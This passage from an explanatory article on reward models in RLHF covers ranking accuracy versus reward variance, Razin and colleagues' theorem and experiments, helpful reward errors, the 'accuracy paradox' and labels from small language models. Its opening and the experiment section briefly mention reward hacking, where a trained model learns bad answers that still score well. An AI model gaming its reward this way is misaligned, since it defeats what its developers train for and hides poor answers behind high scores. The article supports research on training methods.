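and training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train a student. The student writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a policy gradient update makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Developers usually limit how far the student can move from the model it started as, because with enough training it may learn to give bad answers that score well (reward hacking).

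### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

Benchmarks mostly rate reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a second property matters too. Reward variance measures how much the scores differ among the answers that a particular student actually writes. If the student gives answer i with probability $p_i$, the answer scores $r_i$, and the student's average score is $\bar r$, then

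$$\text{reward variance}=\sum_i p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

A reward model can order every pair correctly and still have a variance close to zero, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the gaps between them.

Suppose a student can give three answers to a prompt, with true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. A "flat" reward model ranks them correctly but gives them almost the same score. A "sharp" one scores the best answer much higher than the others but puts the other two in the wrong order, so its ranking accuracy is 2/3 (two of the three pairs). If the student stores a separate internal score for each answer and the learning rate is 1, the first policy gradient step changes the score of answer i by $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $p_i$ is the student's probability of giving that answer, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward weighted by those probabilities.

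| Answer | True quality | Student's probability | Flat model's score | Change | Sharp model's score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% | 0.02 | +0.0024 | 1 | +0.152 |
| B | 0.5 | 40% | 0.01 | +0.0008 | 0 | −0.096 |
| C | 0 | 40% | 0 | −0.0032 | 0.1 | −0.056 |

The reward variance is 0.000056 for the flat model and 0.146 for the sharp one. One training step raises the average true quality of the student's answers from 0.400 to 0.401 with the flat model and to 0.425 with the sharp one, even though the sharp model wrongly scores C above B.

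The flat model's scores are the true qualities divided by 50. If we multiply them by 50, the same step raises average quality to 0.441, which is higher than with the less accurate model. In this example, the flat model did worse only because its scores were too close together.

### The theorem

Razin and colleagues proved that low variance makes improvement slow, however accurate the reward model is. The time a student needs to raise its expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

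$$\frac{1}{(\text{average reward variance})^{1/3}}$$

Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient also can't grow quickly during training. The bound applies to both true quality and the reward model's scores.

For a student that stores one internal score per answer, the minimum training time is inversely proportional to the square root of the variance. In the example, raising average quality by 0.2 takes at least 25 steps' worth of training with the flat model. The minimum with the sharp model is half a step, though the actual time is longer.

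High reward variance alone doesn't guarantee better answers. *MMR1* (2025) gives a lower bound on the expected improvement on a prompt that is proportional to the prompt's reward variance, but this improvement is measured by the reward model's own score, which may be wrong.

Razin and colleagues also proved that for any such simple student, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a high score and ranks all the others in the wrong order. With 100 possible answers, it ranks 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%. The proof works for almost any pair of accuracy levels, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training.

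Accuracy matters more when the reward model only chooses among finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, the student writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gaps between scores don't affect which answer it picks, and no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one.

### Why the best reward model depends on the student

Suppose another student writes answer A only 0.1% of the time and splits the rest equally between B and C. The sharp model's variance then drops from 0.146 to 0.003. Most of the remaining variance comes from its mistake about B and C, so the first step lowers average quality from 0.251 to 0.245. The flat model would still raise average quality very slightly.

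Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. Two reward models can each favour a different good answer, and a model trained with either one will improve quickly only if it already produces the favoured answer fairly often.

They tested this with four public reward models and six students. The table's columns give each reward model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark of ranking accuracy. The cells show how much the student's true reward rose, as estimated by a separate high-quality reward model.

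| Student | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | RM-Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

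The best reward model varies, but some leads are no larger than the variation between runs. With a different policy gradient method (GRPO), RM-Tulu dropped from first to last among the reward models for Llama-3.2-1B.

Accuracy also looks more useful when measured on the student's own answers. By that measure, the reward model that came first was the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, for four of the six students. RM-Gemma had the highest variance and lowest accuracy for every student and came last for four of them.

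### The experiment with a perfectly accurate reward model

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a Pythia student with 2.8 billion parameters. The reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the student. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models.

The researchers made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by multiplying the scores of the stand-in for the truth by 0.001 on half the prompts. They then put all the models on a common scale.

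| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on student's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% student's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Truth, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken model raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, one learned reward model raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse through reward hacking.

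The unaltered truth has a lower reward variance than all five learned models because the common scale sets each model's total variation, over all prompts and answers, to 1. Its reward variance of 0.256 therefore means that about three quarters of its variation was between prompts, which can't help a student choose between answers to the same prompt.

Across the five learned models and the shrunken one, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch of training. With only six models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. In three repeats with a 1-billion-parameter student, the correlation was 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. An average of variance and accuracy usually predicted the gain better, with correlations of 0.94 in the main experiment and 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73 in the repeats.

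### When a wrong score speeds up learning

Most of the same group later found a case in which an error itself helps. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a student that often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes the best one. Policy gradient updates are proportional to an answer's probability, so the common mediocre answer can crowd out the best one.

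Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for a bad one, and the student produces them 1%, 60% and 39% of the time. One training step with the true rewards lowers the probability of the best answer from 1% to 0.86%. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the same step instead raises that probability from 1% to 1.03%.

The true rewards work better at first. They raise the student's average from 0.10 to 0.41 in that step, while the wrong ones leave it slightly lower. But Shang and colleagues prove that the true rewards can take arbitrarily longer than the wrong ones to bring the student close to the best answer, if that answer is rare enough at the start.

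They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one. Giving credit only for satisfying both could teach the model both.

Shang and colleagues also trained four students with 13 reward models each. They tried versions of ranking accuracy that ignore errors unlikely to do harm, and these usually predicted the results better. But the correlation with the student's gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

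### The "accuracy paradox"

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) performed best with moderately accurate reward models. They trained T5 language models of three sizes to answer factual questions and scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models had trained for 2 to 5,730 steps, and their accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% on relevance, 64% to 77% on factuality and 44% to 70% on completeness.

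A reward model that stops training early has learned from fewer examples, so this comes close to a real test of less knowledge. But the evidence is weak for two reasons:

- Chen and colleagues measured the students with other reward models, which were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate. These were barely better than the best reward models under test, so a small difference between students could reflect the judge's own errors.
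- They compared the most accurate reward model with whichever one had produced the best student. If ten reward models taught equally well and only luck separated their students, the most accurate one would come first just a tenth of the time.

The reward models that worked best for training gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones on relevance and completeness, but less variable scores on factuality. Reward variance could therefore explain only part of their advantage.

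### Feedback from small language models

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, to choose the better of two chatbot answers. They first trained it on some of the human choices in a public data set, then had it label the rest. The student models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, learned directly from the labelled pairs, so the theorem about reward variance doesn't apply to them.

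A separate "gold" reward model scored the students' answers. Students trained on OPT-125M's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, and sometimes better. When GPT-4 compared the answers, each kind of student won about half the time.

OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Where they disagreed, the gold model agreed with OPT-125M 44.3% of the time. If we treat the gold model as the truth, the human labels were more accurate by only 0.394 × (0.557 − 0.443), or about 4.5 percentage points, which makes it less surprising that the two sets of labels produced similar students.

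Tao and Li also trained a student only on pairs where OPT-125M contradicted the human label. The student's gold score still rose by 1.79, compared with 2.61 for a student trained on all of OPT-125M's labels. Some of this gain probably came from an earlier step, in which the student learned to imitate the chosen answers. A raw language model can learn how a chatbot replies even from the worse answer of a pair.

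OPT-125M's labels also produced a better student than GPT-4's did. But OPT-125M had trained on thousands of these annotators' choices, while GPT-4 had only a written prompt, so the smaller model may have had more information about the annotators' preferences. A trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as OPT-125M, so size made little difference.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, partly replicated the result. Small models' labels beat human labels on harmlessness questions and on the full data set, but not on helpfulness questions. Training on only the 30% of pairs where the small model was most confident did better than training on all the human labels.

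They then weighted each pair by the small model's confidence. A pair with equal scores gets a weight of 0, and a pair with a gap of 2 gets 0.76. With this weighting, a small model trained on 20% of the human labels produced a better student than the full set of human labels did. These results come from single runs, and they don't separate the effect of the labels' source from the effect of the choice of pairs. Testing human labels on the same confident pairs would separate the two.

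### Where better feedback helps

Several other studies found that better reward models produce better students, or at least no worse ones. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the largest reward model (72 billion parameters) gave the best results on a chatbot benchmark. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy in competition mathematics than a 7-billion-parameter model, which tended to reward longer answers.

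*CleanRM* (2026) tested reward models trained with corrections for wrong labels. Every correction method produced safer students than uncorrected training. For Qwen3-8B, one method raised the safety score from 0.665 to 0.727 on one benchmark and from 0.287 to 0.432 on another.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same student, which began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. The least accurate reward models tended to give worse results. Those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on accuracy all raised the student's average to around 60, as long as they came from the same model family as the student and had trained on similar prompts. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different starting model than the student, even if it was very accurate.

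Among 113 reward models used only to pick the best of 16 answers, accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the result. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results. Both findings are consistent with Razin and colleagues' proof.

Part of the problem may be that ranking accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's knowledge. *R-Align* (2026) studied judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The judges' accuracy in choosing the right answer only weakly predicted how well their students performed after training. A score that also took their reasons into account was a much better predictor, and on the HelpSteer3 benchmark it had a correlation of 0.947 with the students' average performance.

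### Does the better supervisor know less?

Razin and colleagues' shrunken reward model contains the same information as the true scores, because multiplying its scores by 1,000 on the prompts where they were shrunk recovers the originals. Standard GRPO would largely undo the shrinkage, since it divides scores by their spread within each prompt. The shrunken model did worse than learned models that contain less information because its scores were badly scaled, so its failure is not a less-is-more effect.

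The helpful errors that Shang and colleagues describe also require knowledge, because a developer has to know which answers are mediocre to give them low scores on purpose. A reward model that made such errors by accident could help as much, but it could just as easily give low scores to the best answers.

A reward model can be perfectly accurate and still meet Razin and colleagues' conditions for fast improvement. It can do this by giving all sufficiently good answers high scores that are close together and all other answers low scores, with tiny differences within each group to preserve the correct ranking.

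Researchers could therefore test claims like Chen and colleagues' by keeping the accurate model's ranking of the answers to each prompt but replacing its scores with the less accurate model's, sorted into that order. Both models would then use the same set of scores for each prompt and could differ only in which answer gets which score. If the accurate model now produced the better student, its original scores were the problem. If it still produced a worse one across many prompts and repeated runs, the spread of its scores could not be the reason.
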